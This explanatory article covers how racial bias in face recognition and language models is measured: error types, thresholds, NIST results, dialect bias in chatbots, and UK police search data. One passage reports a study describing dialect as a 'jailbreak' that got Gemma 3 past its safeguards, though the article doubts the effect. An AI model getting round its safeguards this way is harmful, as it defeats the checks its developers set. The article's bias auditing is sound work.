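# Racial bias in facial recognition and language models: how to find it, and why harms go undetected and unanswered

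## How face matching and language models can treat racial groups differently

An artificial intelligence system is racially biased if it makes more mistakes about people of one racial group than another, or describes or judges them less favourably. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that British police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer of South Asian heritage, in January 2026 for a burglary in a city he had never visited, because face recognition software had confused him with another man. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can also be less helpful to one group than another. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 sentences to complete. It refused or dodged the task 7.5 percentage points more often for a user who said he was Black than for one who said he was white.

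### How face recognition works

Face recognition software compares two photographs and puts a number on how alike the faces are. The fullest public account of the process, and of where race can affect it, comes from Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory. The steps are these:

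1. A detector finds the face in the image.
2. A feature extractor, usually a neural network, turns the face into a list of numbers. Developers train the network on large sets of photographs with identities attached, but it contains no built-in record of any particular person. In use it mostly processes faces that were never in its training data.
3. A comparator takes two such lists and produces a similarity score. Each vendor picks its own scale, so a score of 0.6 from one product means nothing in another.
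4. The software checks the score against a match threshold, which the operator sets. If the score reaches the threshold, the software reports a possible match.

Problems at an early step affect the later ones. For example, a camera with too narrow a view may crop the top of a tall person's head, and the system can then reject the image at almost any point.

Two kinds of error are possible. A false negative occurs when two photographs of the same person score below the threshold, and a false positive when photographs of two different people score at or above it. Suppose a tester has N pairs of photographs that each show one person, and M pairs that each show two different people. At threshold T:

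- false negative rate = (same-person pairs scoring below T) ÷ N
- false positive rate = (different-person pairs scoring T or more) ÷ M

Raising the threshold T lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate. No value of T eliminates both kinds of error unless every same-person pair scores higher than every different-person pair.

Nearly all operators apply one fixed threshold to everybody, so a difference in scores can become a difference in treatment. Grother and colleagues give the example of elderly Asian men, whose scores run higher than those of young Asian women. That difference is harmless unless the threshold falls between the two groups' scores. If pairs of different elderly men tend to score just above the threshold and pairs of different young women just below it, the system will produce more false positives for the men. A difference in an error rate between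 groups defined by race, sex or age is called a demographic differential.

### One-to-one and one-to-many matching

One-to-one matching checks whether two photographs show the same person, as when a phone unlocks or a border gate compares a traveller with a passport photo. A false negative, which rejects the right person, is usually a nuisance that can be fixed by trying again. A false positive lets an impostor in, which is mainly a problem for the system's owner.

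One-to-many matching searches a reference database of known people (the gallery) for the face in a photograph of an unknown person (the probe image). The search returns a candidate list, which contains either every reference photograph similar enough to reach the threshold or a fixed number of the most similar ones. Testers measure its accuracy with two rates. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that still return a match above the threshold. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of searches for people who are in the database that return the right person.

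A false positive in a database search can affect someone who never used the system, and a larger database creates more opportunities for one. If each comparison had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false positive, a search through a million reference photographs would produce at least one about 63% of the time. Some developers have designed their algorithms to avoid this problem, and Grother and colleagues found several whose FPIR hardly changed with database size.

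Police investigators sometimes search without a threshold and ask for a fixed number of the most similar faces, such as 50. Any search for a person who is not in the database then returns 50 wrong people, so the FPIR is 100% for every racial group. Grother and colleagues conclude that group differences in the algorithm's false positives do not matter in this mode, and that the result depends on how well the human reviewer chooses. Their conclusion holds for the rate but is less clearly true of the list itself, since a group whose members score as more alike may supply wrong candidates who are harder for a reviewer to rule out.

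British police use one-to-many matching in two main ways, according to a 2026 briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. In retrospective facial recognition, police search for a match to a stored image, often from a security camera, after an event. Live facial recognition scans passers-by and compares them with a watchlist of wanted people. The Home Office factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) reports over 25,000 retrospective searches of the national police database a month.

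### Recognition is not face analysis

Face recognition programs are used to identify who is in a photograph. They compare two images and have no built-in list of possible answers. Face analysis programs are used to determine something about the person or the picture, such as whether the person is a man or a woman, how old they are, or whether they are smiling. They need only one image, and their developers build in the possible answers.

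Face recognition and face analysis are often confused. Grother and colleagues complain that much of the debate about biased face recognition rested on two studies of software that guesses a person's sex, the better known of which is Gender Shades, and that neither tested recognition. They still took the studies as a warning that group membership can strongly affect software that processes faces, and that developers differ widely in how well they handle this. But a high error rate in guessing the sex of Black women does not measure how often a police search will confuse one Black woman with another. NIST has since split its tests into a recognition programme and an analysis programme to make their scope clear, according to its *Face Technology Evaluations*.

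### How a language model picks up a stereotype

A language model produces text by repeatedly estimating which word or part of a word is likely to come next. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, much of it copied from the web, adjusting the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit that writing. If writers often put a group of people and an insult close together, the model's predictions will tend to do the same. Then, in post-training, people or automated graders score the model's answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like those that score well.

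A language model can express a stereotype in what it writes about a group or in a decision it makes about a person. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested for both in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, using African American English (AAE), the rule-governed dialect that many Black Americans speak. In one experiment, they invented criminal trials in which the only evidence was a short text by the defendant, and no prompt mentioned race. The models convicted in 68.7% of cases when the text was in AAE and in 62.1% when it was in standard American English. This shows that dialect alone can change a model's decision, although real courts don't decide cases this way and the newest model tested, GPT-4, is now several generations old.

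It also illustrates the difference between overt bias, which appears when someone names the race, and covert bias, which appears when only a name or a way of speaking implies it. (Other researchers call these explicit and implicit bias, though they don't always test for them in the same way.) Asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only favourable adjectives, such as "brilliant". Given a text in AAE and asked about its writer, they produced unfavourable ones, such as "lazy". Hofmann and colleagues think this is because developers are aware of overt racism, so they filter it out of the training text and train against it afterwards, but the common human feedback datasets contain nothing that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects alike. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) later found a similar split: more training data and larger models were associated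 with less explicit bias but more implicit bias.

### Three harms, and what an average hides

Racial bias in these systems can cause three distinct harms. Unequal error rates mean the system works less well for some groups, as when a face search returns more wrong matches for them. Stereotyped portrayal means the system describes a group in demeaning or clichéd terms. Unequal decisions mean people get different outcomes, such as a job or a verdict, because of their race or something that signals it. Each harm needs its own test. For example, GPT-4 would have passed a check on how it portrays Black Americans when asked about them directly, but it still convicted more speakers of African American English (AAE).

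Even a test designed to detect the right harm can miss it by averaging results over everyone. In a hypothetical test, a tester runs 10,000 searches for people who are not in the database, so any match is a false positive.

| | Searches | False positives | FPIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 9,000 | 9 | 0.1% |
| Group B | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 59 | 0.59% |

The vendor can truthfully advertise that the system was right 99.4% of the time, even though a member of group B is 50 times as likely as a member of group A to be falsely matched. Because group B is small, its errors barely affect the overall accuracy. A gap this large is realistic, since Grother and colleagues found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100.

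Reporting accuracy separately for each group can still hide differences in the kinds of errors each group faces. Suppose a system runs 100 searches per group, half for people in the database and half for people who are not, and makes ten errors in each group. Its accuracy is 90% for both. But if group A's errors are all misses and group B's are all false positives, only group B faces wrongful suspicion. Alsayed (2026) makes this argument about police face recognition in *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness*, and reports an overall accuracy of 75%, with false positive rates from 20% to 35% across racial groups. Those figures seem to come from a classification system, though, so they illustrate the arithmetic but don't show how police software performs.

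### How race enters a test

To compare racial groups, a tester must first sort people into them. Photographs and text don't come labeled with a person's race, so every sorting method relies on a proxy, and each proxy leaves something out.

Self-description is the obvious way to label race, since it records how people see themselves, but large photograph collections rarely include it. They may instead have labels from official files, which are not necessarily the words people would use for themselves. According to the annex by NIST (2019), 60.2% of the US police photographs that NIST used were labelled white and 33.3% Black; 3.2% had no label, 1.4% were labelled "unknown", and a few had one of 17 undocumented codes. Broad categories also hide differences within them. False positives in the NIST study were higher for East Asian faces than for South Asian ones, and a single "Asian" label would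 merge the two groups. The meaning of "Asian" also varies by country, and in Britain it usually means South Asian.

Skin tone is less objective than it seems, because a tester's reading of it from an image depends on the lighting and the camera. Grother and colleagues declined to estimate it partly because the estimating software might itself work unequally across groups. Skin tone also doesn't capture the shape of a face. A scale from light to dark would place many East Asian faces beside European ones, although the NIST study found some of the highest false positive rates for East Asians and the lowest for Eastern Europeans.

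Immigration records usually list country of birth. NIST limited its analysis to 24 countries with comparatively little long-distance immigration, where birthplace is a reasonable guide to ancestry. The continuing tests reported in NIST's *FRTE Demographics* compare people born in the same region. This method doesn't work in countries like the United States or Britain, where birthplace is a poor guide to race and where much of the argument over police use of facial recognition is taking place.

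For language models, the usual cues to race are names and dialect. In a name-swap test, the researcher changes only the name on a document. A name may also suggest class, age or religion, and many Black people have names that don't indicate their race. The choice of cue can reverse the result. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) tested whether Meta's Llama 3 70B linked the words "black" and "white" to negative ideas. Post-training cut the model's agreement with openly racist statements from about 50% to 8%, but made it more likely to pair "black" with guilt and weapons. With racially distinctive names in place of the colour words, the biased pairing fell to 38.5%, below the 50% expected from random choice, so a test using only names would have missed the problem.

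Using dialect as a proxy for race misses Black people who do not write in African American English (AAE). Dialect also tends to vary with topic, so Hofmann and colleagues ran their tests twice, once with 2,019 AAE tweets and their translations into standard English, and once with unrelated tweets in each dialect. The first run isolates the dialect and the second is closer to real life; the results broadly agreed. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and garbled text, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard text could not explain the stereotypes.

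Artificial dialect is riskier. Haq and Saldías signalled AAE with one scripted sentence, which they concede may not capture how native speakers write. They report that dialect acted as a "jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards. Gemma 3 dodged 630 prompts from the user who said he was Black and only 116 in AAE, but it dodged just 95 in standard English when the user gave no biography. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from leaving out the biography, and the dialect may have contributed little or nothing.

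### Audits

An audit is a documented test of a system against a stated standard. It matters who carries it out. A developer auditing its own product can see everything but can keep the results to itself, while a hired tester sees only what the client provides. The Home Office, for example, commissions the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test police algorithms. According to *Police use of facial recognition*, the laboratory found no statistically significant racial differences in the main live system at the settings police use, but the algorithm searching the national police database was more likely, in some circumstances, to wrongly include people from certain groups in its results.

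Outsiders can test a system without permission, but they often have only its outputs to work from. OpenAI restricted access to GPT-4, so Hofmann and colleagues couldn't see many of the word probabilities their method relied on and had to modify it. NIST doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups, because developers choose to submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on government photographs and publishes the results by name. In 2019 it tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers, but these were prototypes and not necessarily the versions that customers later bought.

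The "stated standard" is the weak part of the definition. Grother and colleagues noted in 2019 that nobody had formally specified how large a demographic differential was tolerable in any use of biometrics. People often use "no statistically significant difference" instead, but this is a poor substitute because a small enough test will fail to detect even a large difference.

Someone checking a system for racial bias therefore has to start by measuring each type of error for each group. They then need to test different match thresholds, since the same software can look fair at one setting and badly skewed at another. It is worth looking for causes in the training data, the photographs or the make-up of the development team only after taking these measurements. Language models need separate tests for bias in their statements about people and in their decisions. The last step is to find out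 what police officers and other users do with results in practice, whether anyone tracks the errors, whether audits lead to changes, and who has to answer to the person harmed.

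## Measuring face recognition errors by race

Anyone who tests face recognition for racial differences in error rates must choose which photographs to use, which people to compare, where to set the match threshold and how to summarise the results. Each choice can change the measured gap, sometimes by a factor of ten or more.

### How to build the test

A test for false positives compares photographs of different people, and the result depends heavily on how they are paired. If the pairs are random, most will differ in sex, age or continent of origin, and almost any software can tell them apart. Grother and colleagues cite a US Department of Homeland Security study in which pairing people of the same age, sex and race produced false positive rates about 100 times higher than random pairing. NIST therefore compares only people of the same sex, age group and region of birth in its current table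 of one-to-one results.

Testers should use the same threshold for every group, because nearly all real systems do. Many academic studies instead choose a false positive rate, say 0.1%, find the threshold that gives each group that rate, and then compare how often the software misses true matches. This hides any racial gap in false positives, because the tester has set every group's rate to the same value. Grother and colleagues criticise this practice and recommend reporting both error rates for each group at one fixed threshold.

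Product rankings also leave out differences by race. For example, Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that Iris ID's best placing was 112th among more than 350 algorithms, with a false negative rate of 1.08% on border photographs at a false positive rate of one in a million. These figures are useful to an airport that wants short queues, but they don't show who gets falsely matched.

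### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is the best-known study of racial bias in face software. It tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. The programs guessed whether a face was male or female, so the study did not test recognition.

Buolamwini and Gebru thought the existing test collections contained too many light-skinned faces, so they built their own. They gathered photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three Nordic ones (Finland, Iceland and Sweden). They then sorted the faces by sex and by the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point classification of skin that dermatologists use, and counted the top three types as darker. The programs guessed the wrong sex at these rates:

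| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Random guessing would be wrong half the time, so two of the three products did little better than chance on darker-skinned women. The results also show why it helps to analyze race and sex together. Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, so a test that included only men would have found no bias against darker-skinned people.

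The companies later improved these products, but people came to use the 35% figure as a measure of how badly face recognition works on Black women. The Security Industry Association, a US trade body, objected. In *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, Parker rightly points out that the press treated the figure as a finding about recognition accuracy, although the study had not assessed recognition.

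### The 2019 NIST study

To measure the equivalent effects in recognition, NIST ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from four US government collections: police mugshots, portraits from applications for immigration benefits, visa photographs, and pictures of travellers at the border. The first three are mostly good quality, but the border pictures are worse because officers take them quickly. NIST used no images from the web or from security cameras.

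Grother and colleagues found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In the application portraits, false positives were most common among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among those born in Eastern Europe. Some algorithms developed in China did not have high false positive rates for East Asian faces. In the mugshots, false positive rates were highest for American Indians and were also raised for Black and Asian people. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men, and rates were also higher for children and the elderly.

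False negatives followed a different pattern. In the mugshots, the software missed Black people least often and Asian and American Indian people most often. In the border pictures, it tended to miss people born in Africa and the Caribbean more often. Grother and colleagues attribute the difference to image quality, since police take mugshots with a set-up designed to work for all skin colours. They add that the mugshot result may have nothing to do with race, because ageing strongly affects false negatives and the time between photographs could have differed between groups. A test of whether face recognition "works worse on Black people" could therefore give opposite answers depending on the photographs used.

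NIST tested database searches (one-to-many matching) separately, using a single FBI collection of 1.6 million mugshots. It reported higher false positive rates for Black women, but not with every algorithm. It also said that the most equitable algorithms were among the most accurate. This was the first study of racial differences in one-to-many matching, and it covered fewer groups and fewer kinds of photograph than the one-to-one tests.

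Critics have said that NIST's photographs are too good to represent real use. In *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a set of slides updated in December 2025, NIST accepts that it does not have images with every kind of defect, but points out that large racial gaps in false positives appear even in clear frontal portraits. Bad photographs may widen or narrow those gaps, depending on the algorithm, and can also cause false positives themselves. A talk by Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, includes a face only 32 by 24 pixels that scored as highly similar to a different person. So NIST's results are good evidence that the gaps exist, but they don't predict the error rate for a blurred still from a shop camera.

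### "Undetectable" differences and hundredfold gaps

Critics and defenders of face recognition drew nearly opposite conclusions from the NIST study. Critics quoted its gaps of 10 to 100 times. In *The Critics Were Wrong*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, replied that the best algorithms were "neither racist nor sexist" and that their differences between groups were "undetectable", a word taken from the study.

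Part of the explanation is that the two sides were quoting different tests. The gaps of 10 to 100 times come mainly from one-to-one matching. "Undetectable" applies only to some developers' false positives in one-to-many searches. Grother and colleagues name Idemia, and list NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and Real Networks as other developers with stable false positive rates. This is possible because software searching a whole database can adjust each similarity score in light of the others, which it can't do with only two photographs.

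The defenders also relied on false negatives, where NIST had found little difference between groups and which don't address complaints about false positives. ITIF opens its findings with 17 accurate one-to-one algorithms that missed at most 0.49% of Black women and 0.85% of white men. Parker quotes NIST as saying that group differences were "much smaller" than those in the gender-guessing studies, but that passage is in the chapter on false negatives.

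Where ITIF does discuss false positives, its choice of groups matters. It uses NIST's results at thresholds where one in 10,000 comparisons between white men produced a false match. It reports that more than half of the 17 algorithms stayed at or below three in 10,000 for Black men, Asian men and white women, but it leaves out Black women and Asian women. It mentions them two sentences later, at a stricter threshold, where "several" algorithms had false match rates for one group or the other that were up to three times the rate for white men.

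The rest of the disagreement is about whether to divide the error rates or subtract them. Parker gives the example of an algorithm that falsely matched 0.1% of pairs of Black women, 0.025% of pairs of Black men and 0.01% of pairs of white men. Dividing the rates gives a tenfold gap between Black women and white men, while subtracting them gives a gap of 0.09 percentage points, which sounds trivial. ITIF makes the same argument about a Camvi product whose false positive rate was 13 times higher for American Indian women than for white men but still only about one in 10,000.

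The subtraction is a reasonable guide for unlocking a phone, because the software makes one comparison and strangers rarely try. A database search makes thousands or millions of comparisons, and each adds another chance of error. The table below uses Camvi's two rates to show how often a search for someone who is not in the database would return at least one false match. It assumes that everyone in the database belongs to the same group as the person in the probe image, and that the comparisons are independent.

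| Photographs in the database | American Indian women | White men | Ratio | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0008% | 13 | 0.009 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.8% | 12 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 7% | 8.5 | 56 |

With the same software, the same gap between two groups' false match rates can be negligible when comparing two photos and very large when searching a big database. NIST gives essentially this answer to people who ask why its tiny one-to-one error rates matter. In practice, an operator would raise the match threshold for a larger database, which would reduce both groups' false match rates but not necessarily the ratio between them.

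Large racial gaps are not an unavoidable feature of the technology, as its defenders say, since some developers had removed most of theirs by 2019. But members of the public can learn little from this about the system their own police force uses. Parker argues that the FBI and US border authorities buy from the best suppliers, and that weak algorithms are less likely to reach the market. But NIST tested prototypes, and buyers do not always choose well or update promptly. In Britain, the National Physical Laboratory later found racial differences in the algorithm used to search the national police database. Parker also wrote that US police had used face recognition for over a decade without a known mistaken arrest. Grother lists two that soon became known, those of Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey.

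One of Parker's technical objections concerns people born in Somalia, whose false positive rates were far higher than those of their neighbours. With one accurate algorithm, the rate was about 1% for Somalia and 0.07% for Ethiopia, although the two populations are closely related. Parker suspects that the gap comes from mislabelled records or differences in how officials took the photographs. If two photographs of one person carry different names, a correct match counts as a false positive, so mislabelling could inflate the largest gaps. It is much less likely to explain the raised rates across most of Africa and East Asia.

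### Reading NIST's current results

NIST still tests new algorithms. Its current one-to-one table, last updated in March 2025, divides people into 50 groups by combining five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. For each algorithm, NIST sets a threshold that gives an overall false positive rate of three in 100,000, then measures the false positive rate in each group.

To summarise 50 rates in one number, NIST divides the worst group's rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. The geometric mean of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product. If the groups' error rates are e₁ to eₙ, then:

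- score = (largest of e₁ … eₙ) ÷ (e₁ × e₂ × … × eₙ)^(1/n)

A score of 1 means every group has the same error rate, and higher scores are worse. The geometric mean suits error rates that differ by factors of ten or more, because an ordinary average would mostly reflect the few highest rates.

Grother gives enough data for a small worked example, in which an algorithm by the company Innovatrics compares men aged 20 to 35 with other men of the same age and country of birth.

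| Country of birth | False positive rate | Per 100,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 | 4.2 |
| India | 1 in 3,700 | 27 |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 | 38 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 | 63 |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 | 65 |

The geometric mean of these five rates is about 28 per 100,000, so the score is 65 ÷ 28, or 2.3. Dividing the worst rate by the best gives over 15, and dividing it by the ordinary average gives 1.6. All three numbers are correct summaries of the same five rates, and a vendor would naturally prefer the last. (NIST's published score for this algorithm would be different, because it covers all 50 groups.)

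NIST's score compares the worst group with a typical group, so it can improve when more groups are treated badly. If one group out of five has a false positive rate 100 times that of the other four, the score is about 40. If four groups have the high rate and only one has the low rate, the score falls to about 2.5, although far more people are at risk. Readers therefore also need the best and worst rates, which NIST lists beside the score.

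Looking only at young men also misses high error rates among some older women. With the same Innovatrics algorithm and threshold, NIST found a false positive rate of about 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65, more than 200 times the rate for young Polish men.

### Current results for database searches

To test one-to-many matching, NIST now searches for matches to high-quality application portraits in a database of 727,975 border photographs of about 350,000 people. It divides the people into eight groups by sex and region of birth (East Asia, South Asia, West Africa or Eastern Europe). It sets each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who are not in the database return a false match.

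The gap in error rates between groups varies widely by algorithm. In one result NIST highlights, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for Eastern European women. That implies that about 40% of searches for East Asian women who were not in the database returned somebody else. In another, West African women had 19 times the rate of Eastern European women. With a third algorithm, no group had more than three times the Eastern European women's rate. NIST concludes that leading algorithms generally still make more errors for some groups than for others, but that some developers have dealt with the problem since 2019.

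These ratios depend on who is in the database as well as on the software. False matches mostly occur between people of the same sex and region, so a group with more photographs in the database has more chances to be falsely matched. NIST's database contains 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. As a rough correction, NIST suggests dividing each group's FPIR by the number of people from that group in the database. This lowers the ratio for East Asian women from 200 to about 60 and raises the ratio for West African women from 19 to about 50.

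A group can also have more false positives even if it is a minority of the database. NIST gives a hypothetical example of a database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and software that falsely matches one in 100,000 pairs of women and one in 10 million pairs of men. In 1,000 searches for women who aren't in the database, about 200 would return a false match, compared with about eight in 1,000 such searches for men.

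A police force therefore can't apply a ratio from NIST's table to its own searches. The table is useful for comparing algorithms on one fixed task. To learn the ratio for its own system, the force would have to test that system on its own database. NIST warns that the rough correction fails for software that doesn't compare the probe image with every photograph in turn.

### General-purpose AI models as face matchers

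Multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, can also compare faces, even if they weren't designed to. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) showed nine freely available models pairs of faces and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was that both faces belonged to the same person. They dropped one model because it only ever gave two different scores.

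The remaining eight were much worse than specialised face recognition software. The researchers compared them by equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false positives and false negatives are equally common. On a collection with many images of each person, FaceLLM-8B, the only model specially trained on faces, had the lowest rate, at 5.1%. The best general-purpose model, Qwen2-VL-7B, had 8.5%. With fewer images of each person, the rates rose to 29% and 34%, and two models came close to random guessing.

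On the first collection, white faces had the highest equal error rate in five of the eight models, unlike the usual result for face recognition. This isn't enough to conclude that the models are biased against white people. An equal error rate uses a different threshold for each group, so it can't show which group would have more false matches at a single shared threshold. The sample was also small, with about 5,000 comparisons between white people but only 670 between Black people. If half of those 670 showed two different people, a false positive rate of one in 1,000 would produce less than one error on average.

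Öztürk and colleagues also found that inaccurate models could look fair because they made many mistakes about everyone. FaceLLM-8B had the smallest absolute gap in false positive rates between ethnic groups, at 2 percentage points. But on a relative measure of inequality, it did worse than Qwen2-VL-2B, which had an error rate of 34%. A fairness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the error rates. The models had at most 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the results don't show how the largest commercial models would perform.

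### False alerts per face or per alert

Once a system is in use, evaluators must also choose what to divide its errors by. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, reported that between September 2024 and September 2025 its live facial recognition cameras scanned about 3.1 million faces and produced just over 2,000 alerts, ten of which were false.

Dividing the number of false alerts by the number of faces gives a rate of 0.0003%, or one in about 310,000. Dividing it by the number of alerts gives 0.5%, or one in about 200. The first rate is the chance that the system will wrongly flag a passer-by, and it is close to an FPIR because hardly anyone who walks past is on the watchlist. The second is the chance that an officer who receives an alert is looking at the wrong person.

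The rate per alert depends on how many wanted people walk past. If the cameras had scanned crowds of the same size with a tenth as many people from the watchlist, there would have been about 200 correct alerts and still about ten false ones. Nearly 5% of alerts would have been false, even though the software was no worse. The rate per face would have stayed the same, but it can look impressively small just because the police scan so many people.

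Neither rate shows whether the errors fall equally on different races. Eight of the ten false alerts were for Black people. The force said the imbalance was not statistically significant, but that depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If half were, eight or more of ten false alerts would be for Black people about 5% of the time by chance. If 40% were, it would happen about 1% of the time, and Black people would have had six times the false alert rate of other people. With so few errors, even a large racial gap would be hard to prove or rule out.

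A watchlist that contains many Black people also gives Black passers-by more chances to be falsely matched, even if the software is equally good at telling people apart within every racial group. To separate the effect of the software from that of the watchlist, the police would need to know the race of both the people scanned and the people on the list, or run a controlled test with volunteers.

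## Setting the match threshold, worked through with UK police data

Raising the match threshold prevents some false matches but also loses some true ones, and both effects can differ between racial groups. The fullest public example is the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the Cognitec software that British police were then using to search custody photographs in the Police National Database.

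### The test

The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. Of the volunteers, 168 described themselves as White, 111 as Black, 98 as Asian and 24 as mixed or other. The reference database contained about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 from each of six groups (Asian, Black and White women and men). The laboratory ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's own photograph in the database and 3,914 without it.

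The database was balanced, so no group had more false matches simply because it had more photographs. The probe images were good because volunteers posed for them and the photographers retook blurred shots. Real searches often use worse images. In 2026, police inspectors found officers submitting blurred images, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

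With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But a search without one always returns candidates, so the police need a way to tell a real match from the nearest lookalike.

### What each threshold costs

The table gives the true positive identification rate (TPIR) for everyone and the false positive identification rate (FPIR) by group.

| Threshold | TPIR, everyone | FPIR, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
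|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 finds about seven more of every 100 people sought, but nearly all the extra false matches occur in searches for Asian and Black people. At 0.8, the false match rate for Black people is about 140 times the rate for White people. That ratio is imprecise because the White rate seems to be based on a single false match, but the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The rate for Black people is also an average of two very different rates, 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men.

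At a threshold of 0.9, the false matches disappear and the misses become unequal across racial groups. The TPIR is 97.9% for Asian people, 91.3% for White people and 86.9% for Black people, and only 83.0% for Black men. A miss in a retrospective search mostly harms the investigation, and therefore the victim of the crime. It does little harm to the person in the photograph.

A single accuracy figure does not show any of this. The news site Policing Insight reported that the system British police use to search their databases returns the correct identity in 99% of cases. That matches Cognitec's TPIR at a threshold of 0.8. At that setting, one in ten searches for Black women who are not in the database returns somebody else. The threshold is also a policy choice. Police raised it for the national database in 2024 and then lowered it again, long before the public could read the test results.

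### How often a match is right

An officer looking at a match needs to know how likely it is to be the right person. That depends on the two error rates and on how often the person sought is in the database at all. If *p* is the share of searches in which that person is there, then:

- chance that a match is right = (*p* × TPIR) ÷ (*p* × TPIR + (1 − *p*) × FPIR)

The table below applies this calculation, which the laboratory did not publish, to the laboratory's rates at a threshold of 0.8. It assumes that real searches go as well as the test searches did, and that the officer picks the right person whenever that person appears.

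| Person searched for | Right, if half are in the database | Right, if a tenth are in the database |
|---|---|---|
| White | 99.96% | 99.6% |
| Asian | 96% | 73% |
| Black | 95% | 67% |
| Black women | 91% | 53% |

When only a tenth of the people sought are in the database, a match for a Black woman is right only slightly more than half the time, while about one in 275 matches for a White person is wrong. An officer who has learned to trust the software's matches for White suspects would be badly misled if they trusted its matches for Black women as much.

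A slightly higher threshold makes matches much more reliable. At 0.85, again with a tenth in the database, a match for a Black woman is right about 90% of the time. But TPIR falls from 99.0% to 97.4% overall, and from 98.9% to 95.3% for Black men.

### From 180,000 photographs to 19 million

According to the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), increasing the number of photographs in the database tenfold increases the false positive identification rate (FPIR) about tenfold, as long as the FPIR is small.

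The Cognitec test does not state how many photographs the national database holds. Suppose it is 19 million, about 106 times as many as in the test. Multiplying the Asian FPIR of 4.0% by 106 gives more than 400%, which is impossible, so the simple rule fails here. If each added block of photographs has the same independent chance of producing a false match, then for a database *c* times as large:

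- new FPIR = 1 − (1 − old FPIR)^*c*

The last column of the next table also accounts for the real database being unbalanced. It assumes that each group's share of the photographs equals its share of the 2020–22 arrests that the laboratory cites, and that the system confuses people only with others of the same ethnicity and sex. The laboratory found that most, but not all, wrong candidates belonged to the same group as the person searched for.

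| Person searched for | FPIR at 0.8 in the test | 19 million photographs, balanced | 19 million photographs, in proportion to arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 9.9% | over 99.9% | 49% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 99.7% | 92% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 96% | 12% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 34% | 20% |
| White women | 0.1% | 10% | 8% |

The make-up of the database changes which group fares worst. Police arrest few Black women, so the database holds relatively few photographs that could be mistaken for any one of them, and Asian men fare worst instead. The table omits White men because the test found no false matches for them at a threshold of 0.8, leaving nothing to scale up. Their true rate is unlikely to be zero in a database with about 13 million photographs of White men, over 400 times as many as in the test.

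These estimates are probably too high, because some faces are much easier to confuse than others, and some of the extra false matches from a larger database would go to people who would already have had one. Still, a threshold of 0.8 would be a poor filter for a database of this size. At 0.85, the figures in the last column would fall to about 7% for Black women and 17% for Asian men.

Police can also leave the threshold low and rely on officers to reject false matches. But *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) found that how well reviewers spot them depends on the algorithm and its security configuration.

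### What zero errors can rule out

At a threshold of 0.9, the test recorded no false matches for its 60 Black women, but 60 people are too few to show that the risk at that setting is zero.

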